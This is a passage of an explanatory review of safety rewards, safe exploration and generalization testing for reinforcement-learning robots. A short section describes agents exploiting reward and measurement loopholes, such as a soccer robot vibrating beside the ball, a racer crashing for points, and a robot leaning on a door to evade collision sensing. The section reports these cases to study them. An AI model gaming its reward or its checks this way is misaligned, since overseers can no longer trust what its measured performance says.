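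Lee and colleagues show why the third step is needed. They asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two students gave the distance term the wrong sign, so the arm was rewarded for moving away from the cabinet. Another set the penalty on actions to 1, where the benchmark's designers had used 7.5. Policies trained on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44, on a scale where the benchmark's own reward scores 1. Their method, HEPO, raised this to 0.94 by also using the task reward, and it did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

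The final behaviour usually shows in which direction the weight is wrong:

| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions or temperatures are the same as with the task reward alone | The weight is below break-even, or the term is a potential | Raise the weight, or add the penalty directly |
| The robot stands still from early in training | Penalties outweigh the task reward before the robot has learned the task | Train on the task first |
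| The robot crouches or shuffles even when nothing is wrong | The penalty also applies to safe states | Make the penalty nearly zero until the robot approaches the limit |
| The robot refuses harder jobs, such as stairs or high speeds | The penalty exceeds what the job pays | Lower the weight, or pay more for hard jobs |
| The robot falls or crashes early | Each further step costs more than it earns | Make ordinary steps worth more than zero |

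Some auxiliary rewards work only within a narrow range of weights. Raising the weight of Liang and colleagues' energy reward by half stopped their robot at high speeds, and halving the weight of Ségas and colleagues' thermal reward removed its advantage.

### How robots exploit the terms

Even a well-chosen weight doesn't help if the robot can collect the reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list examples of this. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. In another, a racing agent kept crashing into obstacles because this earned more reward than driving round the track.

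Safety terms have similar loopholes. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot 2 points each time it leaves a danger zone. The robot can score more by stepping in and out of the zone than by delivering parcels. Potential-based shaping closes this loophole because the robot loses as many points when it enters the zone as it gains when it leaves. A direct penalty for each step in the zone also closes it and, unlike a potential, discourages the robot from going in.

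Loopholes in measurement are harder to close. If the robot detects collisions by a jump in motor current, it isn't penalized for contact that builds up slowly. It could learn to lean on a glass door until the door gives way, without recording a collision. Neither a potential nor a constraint would help, since both rely on the same faulty signal. The engineer needs a separate measurement that the robot isn't trained on, such as the force on the door or an inspection of the robot's casing.

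The total reward can also hide the problem. In some of Freitag and colleagues' tests, policies trained on the full reward from the start earned a higher total than those trained in two stages, mostly on tasks where the robot had earned reward from the behaviour terms without learning the task. A robot can do this by barely moving, for example, because that keeps its jerk low.

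## Exploring a new environment without damage

A robot that keeps learning in a new building has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and it can break before it learns to avoid damage. Curiosity rewards speed up learning by encouraging the robot to try unfamiliar things, but many of these are dangerous. Researchers have dealt with this by changing what the curiosity reward favors, and by letting a more cautious controller take over when the robot is in danger.

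### How curiosity leads to hazards

Most learning algorithms explore by adding random variation to the robot's actions. A robot arm that does this spends most of its time moving through empty air. A curiosity bonus gives exploration a direction. A *novelty* bonus is larger in states that the robot has rarely visited. A *prediction-error* bonus grows with the error of a neural network that predicts what the robot will sense next. Both should fade as the robot gets to know a place, but the prediction error never disappears where outcomes are random. The weight of a curiosity bonus in the total reward can also shrink over time, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

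Hazards stay novel for longer than safe places because the robot avoids them. Suppose the delivery robot has taken 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them in the main corridor and one at the top of a staircase. A common novelty bonus is the negative natural logarithm of the share of steps spent in a state, which gives 2.3 points in the corridor and 9.2 at the top of the stairs. The bonus at the stairs keeps growing as long as the robot avoids them. Surprise minimisation would instead keep the robot in the corridor.

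Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured the danger of exploring a grid world with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which it slips at random. Their agents explored for 10,000 steps without a task. One was rewarded for *information gain*, the amount it expected an observation to improve its model of the world. It discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn how the unpredictable ice behaved and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the information-gain agent.

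The sum worked because empowerment is low on ice. But the agent had to learn this from experience, so it could avoid the ice only after slipping on it. The advantage was also smaller for a second kind of agent that learned its model of the world from images.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an option that was bad before may have become the best one. If the agent repeatedly has chances to destroy itself, it will eventually either do so or lose the ability to. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

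The theorem implies that no learning method can be guaranteed both to master every environment and to survive it. It doesn't predict that a delivery robot will break, because no real robot explores as thoroughly as the theorem assumes. Cohen and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help.

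### When curiosity outweighs self-preservation

If curiosity is added to a robot's other rewards, the robot can drain its battery to seek novelty. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested this with an agent that had to maintain its energy and physical health. Each move used energy, some squares restored energy or health, and others did damage. The richest resources were far from the start, so the agent had reason to explore.

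One version of the agent maximised the sum of its energy, health and novelty rewards. The other used C-MORE, a method that gives priority to whichever need is least satisfied. It scores a course of action as

*V* = −Σ exp(−(*V*ₖ − *c*ₖ))

where *V*ₖ is the expected total reward for need *k* and *c*ₖ is a priority that the designer sets. Al-Husaini and Rolf used 5 for energy and health and 0 for curiosity. Suppose the delivery robot can explore a basement, worth 2 for energy and 10 for curiosity, or stay near its dock, worth 6 for energy and 4 for curiosity. The basement has the higher sum, 12 against 10. With C-MORE, the basement scores −20.1 and the dock −0.4, so the robot stays near the dock. The exponential makes a shortage in one need so costly that no amount of curiosity can compensate for it.

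The table gives the share of time steps on which the agent's running total for a need was clearly negative, over ten runs of 100,000 steps:

| Grid and need | Simple sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| 7 × 7, physical health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| 7 × 20, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| 7 × 20, physical health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The C-MORE agent found the distant resources at least about as reliably, so its caution did little to hinder its search. However, the novelty reward could reach nearly 8 points per step, while the best resource added 3 points to each need. A smaller weight on novelty might have narrowed the gap, but Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report trying one. Their grids were also less demanding than a real environment, because an agent could keep going with a negative energy total, but a robot can't keep going with a flat battery.

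### Learning to touch gently

A robot that handles objects can't avoid contact, so it needs to be curious about touching things without hitting them. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues trained a Shadow Dexterous Hand to do this in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The hand has five fingers with touch sensors in the tips, and its 20 motors move it by pulling on tendons, which makes it prone to wear.

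They defined an *impact* as the increase in force on a fingertip from one step to the next. The penalty for an impact of *m* newtons is

(1 − *a*(*m*)) × *m*, where *a*(*m*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2(*m* − 2)))

The factor *a*(*m*) expresses how acceptable the impact is. The penalty is 0.12 points for an impact of 1 newton, 1 point for 2 newtons, and almost 5 points for 5 newtons. The penalty is intrinsic because the hand can calculate it from its own sensors.

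The task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons, which earned 1 point and ended the attempt. If a fingertip goes from no force to 5 newtons in one step, the attempt scores about −4 points. If it builds the force over ten steps of half a newton each, which takes half a second, the penalties total only 0.24 and the attempt scores about 0.76. A gentle press therefore scores higher than no contact, which scores zero.

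With only the task reward and the penalty, the simulated hand learned to avoid touching anything, because the penalties came long before the first reward. Without the penalty, it learned the task quickly but struck the block hard.

Huang and colleagues first tried to restore contact with ordinary curiosity, a bonus for movements whose results a set of five networks failed to predict. The hand found it could satisfy this curiosity by moving its fingers into interesting positions, and it still didn't learn the task. They then made the hand curious about the penalty itself. Five networks predict the penalty for each action, and the hand earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. The combined signal is

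*a*′ × (surprise) + (1 − *a*′) × (penalty)

where *a*′ is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Light touches are therefore worth investigating, while a hard blow costs points however surprising it is. The bonus applies only when there is a penalty, so the hand can't earn it without touching something.

With this bonus, the hand learned to press the block gently, and it learned as quickly as the hand trained without any penalty. In a separate test without a task, Huang and colleagues recorded the largest impact in each attempt that involved contact. These impacts were typically 5 to 15 newtons with ordinary curiosity alone, and 0 to 5 newtons with the impact penalty added. Both kinds of curiosity gave this lower range, but the hand that was curious about the penalty touched the block more.

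A harder version used a block that "broke" at any impact above 3 newtons. Breaking it lost the hand 0.5 points and ended the attempt, while success earned 5 points. The hand trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times, then learned to avoid it. Adding a penalty for small impacts made the hand bolder, because it could learn to tell a light touch from a heavy one before the block broke. Curiosity about the penalty again led to the fastest learning.

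On the real hand, curiosity about the penalty again worked best on both tasks, with three training runs per method. Agents that acted at random or used a standard prediction-error bonus often hit the foam block with more than 5 newtons of force and didn't solve the tasks consistently. This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, although the tasks were very simple and the researchers didn't measure wear on the tendons.

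The penalty also does not cover steady force. The hand could raise its force to 20 newtons, enough to crush a ripe tomato, in half-newton steps for a total penalty of about 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising total force or motor torque in future work.

Later work has refined the touch signal. *ContactExplorer* (2026) argues that the 2019 measure, which gives one value for the whole hand, is too coarse to teach varied ways of using the fingers. It instead rewards new combinations of finger and object region. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) reward a simulated gripper for uncertainty about what it will feel. The gripper grasped objects far more often with this reward than with one for uncertainty about what it would see. Neither reward penalises pressing too hard. Force penalties are still used elsewhere, for example in *Gentle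 Manipulation Policy Learning via Demonstrations from VLM Planned Atomic Skills* (2025), where each short skill, such as pulling a handle, has its own reward. *Tabero* (2026) reduced contact forces without lowering task success, but reports that extremely gentle handling still makes a robot less reliable.

### Curiosity in a crowd

Curiosity can also make the finished robot safer. In *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023) trained a simulated robot to cross a space with ten walkers who couldn't see it, so avoiding them was entirely up to the robot. It earned 0.25 points for reaching the goal, lost 0.25 for a collision, and also lost points for coming within 0.2 metres of a person.

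They added two curiosity bonuses to an existing method, each with a weight of 0.01. One is a prediction-error bonus called ICM. The other, RE3, rewards states that differ from those the robot has already visited. They tested each finished policy in 1,000 random scenes of two kinds, one in which half the walkers cross a circle and another in which all of them cross a square room:

| Method | Success, circle | Success, square | Average time, circle | Average time, square |
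|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 94.0% | 94.8% | 11.3 s | 10.5 s |
| ICM | 96.8% | 97.0% | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| RE3 | 97.1% | 95.8% | 11.0 s | 10.2 s |
| ORCA, a standard avoidance rule without learning | 76.9% | 84.0% | 13.9 s | 12.9 s |

The paper gives no separate collision rates. Collisions can't exceed failures, so at most 6.0% of the circle scenes ended in a collision without curiosity, 3.2% with ICM and 2.9% with RE3. In the square room the limits were 5.2%, 3.0% and 4.2%, in the same order. The improvement in the circle is too large to come from luck in the choice of scenes, but RE3's gain in the square could. All the methods started from the same network weights, so the results don't show how much they would vary between training runs.

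Without curiosity, the robot learned early to keep well away from people and then only refined that route. It had little experience of passing close to someone, so it never learned to do it well. In one example scene, the robot with a curiosity module (ICM) took 11.8 seconds after 2,500 training episodes and 25 seconds after 5,000, when it was still trying out unfamiliar situations. After training it took 9.2 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the robot without curiosity.

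Curiosity helps most when the task reward gives little guidance. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) trained several robots to avoid one another. Without rewards for progress, their success rate was 37.2% without curiosity and 75.0% with it. *Hyp2Nav* (D'Amely di Melendugno, Flaborea and colleagues, 2024) combines curiosity with a much smaller network for robots moving through crowds.

All of this learning took place in simulators, where collisions do no harm. Even a robot that succeeded in 97% of its 10,000 training episodes from the start would have failed 300 times, and in a real corridor some of those failures would have been collisions with people.

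### Exploring the edge of the familiar

A robot could also learn to look for situations that are only moderately unfamiliar. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy in a simulator to visit the boundary of the region that the simulator models well. The policy stays fixed while the robot collects data there, so engineers can test it thoroughly before it runs on a real robot. They then use the data for the next round of training.

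A bonus for being near the boundary doesn't work, because the robot drives to the best spot and stays there. A reward for each increase in uncertainty fails for the same reason that potential-based reward shaping can't change the best policy. Moving along the boundary leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the robot earns nothing for it. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore use two terms. One draws the robot towards a chosen level of uncertainty and pushes it back if it goes further. The other rewards it for moving along the boundary.

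In their simulation, a point moving on a flat surface followed the boundary and still reached its goal. They drew the map of uncertainty by hand, but a real robot would need to estimate uncertainty reliably in the places where it has little data.

### Stopping the robot before it gets hurt

A penalty can't prevent the action that triggers it, because the robot receives the penalty after acting, and the learning algorithm often changes the policy only after many more actions. A real robot can break in the meantime. Predictive penalties such as intrinsic fear arrive before the accident, but the robot still has to learn from them before they change its behaviour. Three other approaches limit the damage by using knowledge that the robot has before it starts.

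**A cautious prior policy.** Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the robot a policy that is safe but performs poorly, and let it explore only while it can still fall back on that policy. Their method, SOOPER, works as follows:

1. The robot keeps a running total of the harm it has done on the current trip.
2. Before each action, it estimates how much more harm would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. The estimate rises where its model of the world is uncertain.
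3. If the total would reach a set limit, the cautious policy acts instead.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the delivery robot has already accumulated 0.3. If an action is estimated to add at most 0.5, the robot may take it. If the estimate is 0.9, perhaps because the floor looks unfamiliar, the cautious policy takes over.

The robot trains its new policy inside its learned model, where it earns a curiosity bonus for uncertainty. In the real world, uncertainty counts as harm, and this difference largely removes the conflict between curiosity and safety. Each simulated run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and the robot receives the reward that policy would have earned from there. The robot therefore gains nothing by relying on the cautious policy unless it has no better safe option.

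Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every training episode. Because this is an average, the harm in a single episode can still exceed the limit. The guarantee holds only if the cautious policy is safe in every world the robot considers possible and the real world is one of them.

They tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the cautious policy while staying within the safety limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than most of the hardware demonstrations of safety rewards, because it covers the learning as well as the finished policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports safe learning on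 real hardware. Its method requires each plan to be safe in a set of sampled models and limits the model's uncertainty instead of adding a curiosity bonus.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot explore freely until its height or tilt leaves a safe region. A recovery controller, trained only to stand the robot up, then takes over until the robot is back in the region. The region grows as training continues.

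The takeovers complicate learning, because the algorithm may credit the policy with movements that the recovery controller made. SafeExplorer updates the policy only from steps the policy controlled. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeded. The table shows the average number of falls during training in simulation, over ten runs:

| Simulated robot | Standard training | Recovery controller plus a reward penalty | Constraint on falls, no recovery controller | SafeExplorer |
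|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 1,135 | 17 | 15 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 55,202 | 838 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 5,410 | 37,364 | 830 |

CPO, the constraint method in the table, was supposed to limit falls to 0.05 per episode. It worked as well as SafeExplorer on the easiest robot, but on the Go1 it averaged 0.96 falls per episode. Daneshmand and colleagues say this is because such constraints penalise falls only after they happen. On the Ant, CPO led to about as few falls as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward.

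The main reported reductions in falls, from 21 to 255 times, exclude falls that happened while the recovery controller was learning. Including them, the reductions are 21.3 times for HalfCheetah, 2.0 for the Ant and 2.8 for the Go1. The method also needs a good recovery controller. With poor ones, a simulated two-legged walker fell about three times as often as with standard training. Even 830 falls would still be too many for most real robots.

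**Training only in simulation.** Any reward, including curiosity, is safe to use in a simulator. But the robot learns nothing about hazards that the simulator leaves out, and it can't safely adapt on site unless engineers add one of the other protections.

| Approach | What it needs beforehand | When it limits damage |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A way to sense harm, and a suitable weight | After the policy has learned from the penalty |
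| Cautious prior policy | A safe policy, a measure of harm with a limit, and a model that can estimate its own uncertainty | Before each action |
| Recovery controller | A safe region, and a controller that can bring the robot back to it | When the robot leaves the region |
| Simulation only | A simulator that includes the relevant hazards | During all of training, but not afterwards |

These approaches work well together. A simulator can supply the cautious policy or recovery controller that protects the robot while a reward for gentle behaviour teaches it to need less protection. But they can all fail at once in a new building. If the simulator had no glass doors, the cautious policy may drive into one. A fear model may not recognise the door either, and a recovery controller that monitors height and tilt won't react until the robot has hit it.

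## Testing whether safe behaviour carries over to new environments

A delivery robot that learned to avoid every wall in its first building may still drive into a glass door in its second. To find the cause, engineers need to know whether they carried over the policy, the reward, or a model that the reward relies on, since any of these can fail while the others still work.

### Policy, reward and model

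Most robots in the experiments so far ran a *frozen policy*, which didn't change after training. A test therefore has to check whether the behaviour learned from the reward still keeps the robot safe in a new environment.

If the robot keeps learning in the new building, its reward has to work there too. The robot can still compute a torque penalty, but not Wu and colleagues' tool-life reward, which depends on a simulator. The reward must also still favour the right behaviour. A torque penalty weighted for a 3-kilogram load could make standing still the best option when the robot has to carry 8 kilograms.

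Some rewards also contain a model, such as a fear model or a model of how motors heat up. The robot can compute such a reward in any environment, but the reward is misleading wherever the model's predictions are wrong.

Separate tests can show whether the policy, the reward or the model failed. Running the copied policy in the new building tests the policy. Training a fresh policy with the old reward, preferably in a simulated copy of the building, tests the reward. Comparing the model's predictions with what happened tests the model.

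### Designing the test

Suppose the delivery robot trained in simulated corridors between 1 and 3 metres wide. If it succeeds in an unseen corridor 2.2 metres wide, which is within that range, it didn't just memorise its training corridors. But that success is little evidence that it can handle a corridor 0.8 metres wide, which is outside the range. Published work counts both as new environments, so a report of success in "unseen" environments is hard to interpret without knowing which kind were tested.

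A fair test could follow these steps:

1. Name what is new, for example the layout, terrain, load, body, climate or task. Change one of these at a time before combining them, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a failure.
2. Keep the new conditions out of training and out of the choice of weights. An engineer who picks the safety weight that works best in the test building has made that building part of the training.
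3. Test at several distances from the training conditions, since a method may cope with a small change and fail completely after a larger one.
4. Measure harm in physical units, such as collisions per trip, closest approach to a person, peak motor temperature or the number of cycles before a part fails. Report task success as well, because a robot that refuses to move has no collisions.
5. Compare the new reward with a plain penalty that has had just as much tuning, and with a robot that simply moves more slowly.
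6. Repeat the training several times and run enough trials of each policy.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) is an example of keeping new conditions for testing. The researchers tested simulated robots with physical parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, which they classed as outside the training distribution, and added more obstacles. The fifth step matters because a tuned penalty can be hard to outperform. In simulations by Ségas and colleagues, a strong torque penalty produced most of the cooling that the thermal reward did.

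### How many trials are enough

The safest drone trained by Daubt and Redder failed in one layout out of 100. Its true failure rate could still be well above 1%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing at most one failure in 100 trials would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

or nearly 4%. This is unlikely but possible, and statisticians usually rule out only rates that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, one failure in 100 is compatible with any true rate up to about 5%.

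An engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1%. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 300 trials without failing. In general, *n* trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so 30 successful runs on a real robot only show that it is below about 10%. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 475 trials in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

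Comparing two rewards takes even more trials. Suppose a robot trained with a plain penalty fails on 5% of trials and a new reward halves that rate. An engineer would need about 900 trials with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Far fewer trials are enough to detect a difference as large as Daubt and Redder's, with 18 failures against one.

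Some measures give more information per trial than success or failure. A trip without a collision counts as a success whether the robot passed the door frame at 2 centimetres or at 50, but recording its closest distance to the frame distinguishes the two. Testing a tool until it breaks also gives a number, which is why three trials per tool were enough for Wu and colleagues to show that tools lasted much longer.

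The engineer also has to count the right thing for the claim. Three hundred trips through one new building give an upper limit on the failure rate for that building only. A claim about new buildings in general requires tests in many buildings, and a claim about a reward, rather than one trained policy, requires several training runs.

### Choosing a reward for many environments

Engineers could also search directly for a reward that works across many environments. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimal reward framework. They separate the designer's measure of success, which they call *fitness*, from the reward that the agent learns from:

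*r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the lifetime history of an agent that starts from scratch and learns from the reward *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that history. The average is over the environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. The best reward can differ from the fitness measure because agents have short lives and learn imperfectly. Rewarding an action that leads to success only later may help them learn in time.

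In the first experiment, an agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners, which gives six possible layouts. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate on the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a life of 20,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave 0.5 points for having just eaten when both boxes were open and −0.05 for most hungry states, but only −0.01 when a box was opening. The agent therefore had a reason to open boxes while they were still empty. By the time food appeared, it had learned how to reach the boxes. It then ran back and forth between them, while agents with the best reward based on meals alone mostly waited beside one box.

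The second experiment used a 3 × 3 grid with a worm hidden at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared in one of the other corridors. The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty:

*r* = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated after one step earns nothing from the second part, and one repeated after ten steps earns 0.9β₂. Agents rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, because their model of the world kept predicting food where they had found it before. Agents that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward had β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, and agents that learned from it ate about 409.

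These results show that a reward can capture what many environments have in common while each agent learns the details of its own environment. But Singh and colleagues tested the rewards on the same range of environments they had used to choose them, so they didn't test any conditions outside that range. Neither experiment included damage. An engineer could include it by defining fitness as the number of parcels a robot delivers before it breaks down, then searching for a reward that gives high fitness across many simulated buildings.

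### Learned rewards and changed bodies

Trying every reward function becomes impractical when the reward has more than a few adjustable numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) learned the reward function instead. Theirs is a recurrent neural network that takes in the agent's whole history and outputs a reward at each step. An agent starts with a random policy and learns from this reward alone. The algorithm then adjusts the network in the direction that would have increased the agent's total task reward over its lifetime, and repeats this with new agents and new tasks.

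One test environment contained three kinds of object. Their values were set at random in each lifetime, between −1 and 1 for object A, −0.5 and 0 for object B, and 0 and 0.5 for object C. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C, settle on the better one and avoid B. The reward network had learned to discourage contact with a hazard common to all lifetimes, without a designer specifying it.

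Zheng and colleagues then froze the reward and changed the agents. One test swapped the commands for left and right, and those for up and down. Another added four diagonal moves, and a third used a different learning algorithm. All of these agents learned successfully from the frozen reward, because it depended on what happened in the grid rather than on which command caused it.

Zheng and colleagues tried two methods that train a policy on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next. Both did much worse than the learned reward when the commands changed meaning. When nothing changed, one of them, RL², did better than the learned reward because its policy could already move around the grid, while an agent with the learned reward had to start from random behaviour.

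This disadvantage is serious for a robot. Suppose a technician wires a delivery robot's left and right motors the wrong way round. A frozen policy would steer it into the walls it should avoid. A reward based on the robot's surroundings would still be correct, but the robot would have to relearn how to steer, and would probably hit several walls first. Zheng and colleagues ran their experiments in grid worlds, where collisions do no damage.

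Starting from a cautious policy can also help a robot stay safe while it learns in a new environment. Besides testing on a real race car, Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulations with the wrong physics, then continued training with the correct physics. The robots stayed within the safety limits throughout learning in every simulated task.

### Surprise minimisation on unseen game levels

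*Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (Chen, 2020) tested whether a reward for familiar observations helps a policy in places it hasn't visited. The experiments used Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates a new level for each attempt. The agents trained on a limited set of levels and then played levels from the game's full range. The same generator produced both sets, so this is a test on new samples.

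In two games, Chen applied a surprise term like SMiRL's to the screen's pixels and added a small multiple of it to the game's own points. In BossFight, where the player dodges lasers and destroys a spaceship, the agent with the surprise term scored higher than the ordinary agent on the test levels throughout. In CoinRun, where the player avoids monsters and looks for a coin, it scored lower than the ordinary agent in training and about the same on the test levels. The printed CoinRun scores for the ordinary agent are 7.78 on training levels and 9.37 on test levels. These contradict the paper's account of a gap between training and testing, so the two numbers may be swapped.

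A more powerful model of the screen, a neural network called a variational autoencoder, raised the training score in CoinRun faster but didn't improve the test score. Chen suggests that this version fitted the training levels too closely. He also reports that the agent performed poorly whenever the surprise term dominated the reward, and he weighted that term 100 times as heavily in CoinRun as in BossFight. An engineer who had to find a new weight for each building would lose much of the advantage of a general-purpose reward.

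The better result came in the game where staying intact is part of the goal. This is consistent with Berseth and colleagues' claim that the reward suits unstable environments, but two games aren't enough to confirm the claim.

### Frozen policies on unfamiliar maps

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what happens as conditions move away from the training range. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2 on five simulated maps with round obstacles, all 0.6 metres in radius, and tested each policy 500 times on each of three new maps. The easiest kept the rows of obstacles from training but added more of them and swapped the start and the goal. The second had narrower passages. The third had still tighter gaps and obstacles of different sizes, one of them square. Cinun and Hu also ran some of the policies on a real robot, 30 times in each of two layouts.

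One competitor was CBF-RL, the combination of barrier reward and filter that Yang and colleagues designed for humanoids. Another was SEA-Nav, a safe-navigation method for four-legged robots. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal, with each method's safety filter, if it had one, switched on:

| Method | Training maps | Easiest new map | Narrower passages | New shapes, tightest gaps | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
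|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not reported | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

SEA-Nav shows why a test needs environments that differ from training by varying amounts. It did slightly better on the easiest new map than in training, and failed every time on the hardest. CBF-RL declined more steadily and, in simulation, still outperformed ordinary training, so its barrier reward carried some safety over to new maps. But on the hardest map, 53.6% of its runs ended in a collision or fall and another 15.4% ran out of time.

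Before each command, SAFTER's filter checks whether the robot could still brake safely by comparing its predicted braking path with 120 laser readings at 20 future moments. If it couldn't, the filter changes the command as little as possible. An ordinary barrier filter checks only the current distance and speed, and can let the robot reach a position where it can't brake in time. SAFTER's learning algorithm also uses information about how the filter altered each command. When Cinun and Hu removed this information but left the filter unchanged, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, so the filter alone couldn't make up for a badly trained policy.

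The training reward also included a penalty for needing correction, similar in purpose to the one in CBF-RL. Removing it reduced the share of runs ending in a collision or fall from 1.2% to 0.2% on the easiest map, from 11.4% to 1.8% on the second, and from 38.6% to 20.6% on the hardest. About 3% to 4% of runs then ran out of time, which slightly lowered overall success on the easiest map. In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the auxiliary reward supplied nearly all the safety that remained after they removed the filter. The results may differ because a penalty for corrections helps a robot that will run without a filter, but teaches a robot that keeps its filter to avoid corrections it will need in unfamiliar places.

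In the first real layout, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 hardware runs and CBF-RL in 19, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, SAFTER succeeded in 23 and its best competitor in 5, which chance can't explain. Each simulated test used one new map per difficulty level, and the published spread measures variation between batches of test runs, not between training runs. Cinun and Hu designed SAFTER themselves, and CBF-RL's designers might have tuned CBF-RL better for this task.

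The same loss of safety appears outside robotics. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that control simulated patients' blood sugar. Policies that met the safety limits in training often broke them with unseen patients. Adding a filter that blocked unsafe actions during testing increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for the stronger algorithms.

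### Danger predictors on new tasks

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a danger predictor in one task and used it to protect a robot that was learning another. Their *safety critic* is a network that estimates the discounted chance of a future failure if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *s* is a failure, otherwise γ × (average of *Q* at the next step)

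The robot first learns an easier task in a place where failures do no harm, and its critic learns from those failures to estimate how risky an action is. In the new task, the robot rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If every action it considers is too risky, it takes the least risky one. The risk estimate could also serve as a fear penalty in the reward.

The discount and the threshold both affect how early the critic intervenes. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, so the critic blocks the action. If the failure is seven steps ahead, it scores 0.08 and the critic allows the action. A robot that needs ten steps to stop would need a higher discount or a lower threshold.

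In simulation, a four-legged Minitaur robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to walk at 0.4, or at the old speed with 25% more friction. At the higher speed, it fell in about 5% of attempts during learning with the critic and about three times as often without it. A simulated robot hand learned to turn a cube 90 degrees, then had to turn it 135 degrees. It dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but a hand trained without the critic ended up better at the task, because the critic had made the robot too cautious for the harder movement.

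The paper proves that every policy the robot tries in the new task stays within the risk threshold, assuming that the critic is exact and that its training data cover every state and action the robot will meet. The second assumption usually fails in a new environment. A robot that has to walk a third faster may stay close to states it has already visited, but one that meets a glass door for the first time would not.

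In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured how much worse such predictors get when the scene changes. They scored several of them on recorded runs of three manipulation tasks, before and after such changes. On the real robot arm, the changes were unfamiliar objects nearby and different cable layouts. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of dangerous runs that a predictor flags and the share of safe runs that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

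| Task | Critic like Srinivasan and colleagues', familiar | Same critic, changed | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulation) | 85% | 66% | 93% | 80% |
| Carrying a nut to a peg (simulation) | 52% | 49% | 75% | 65% |
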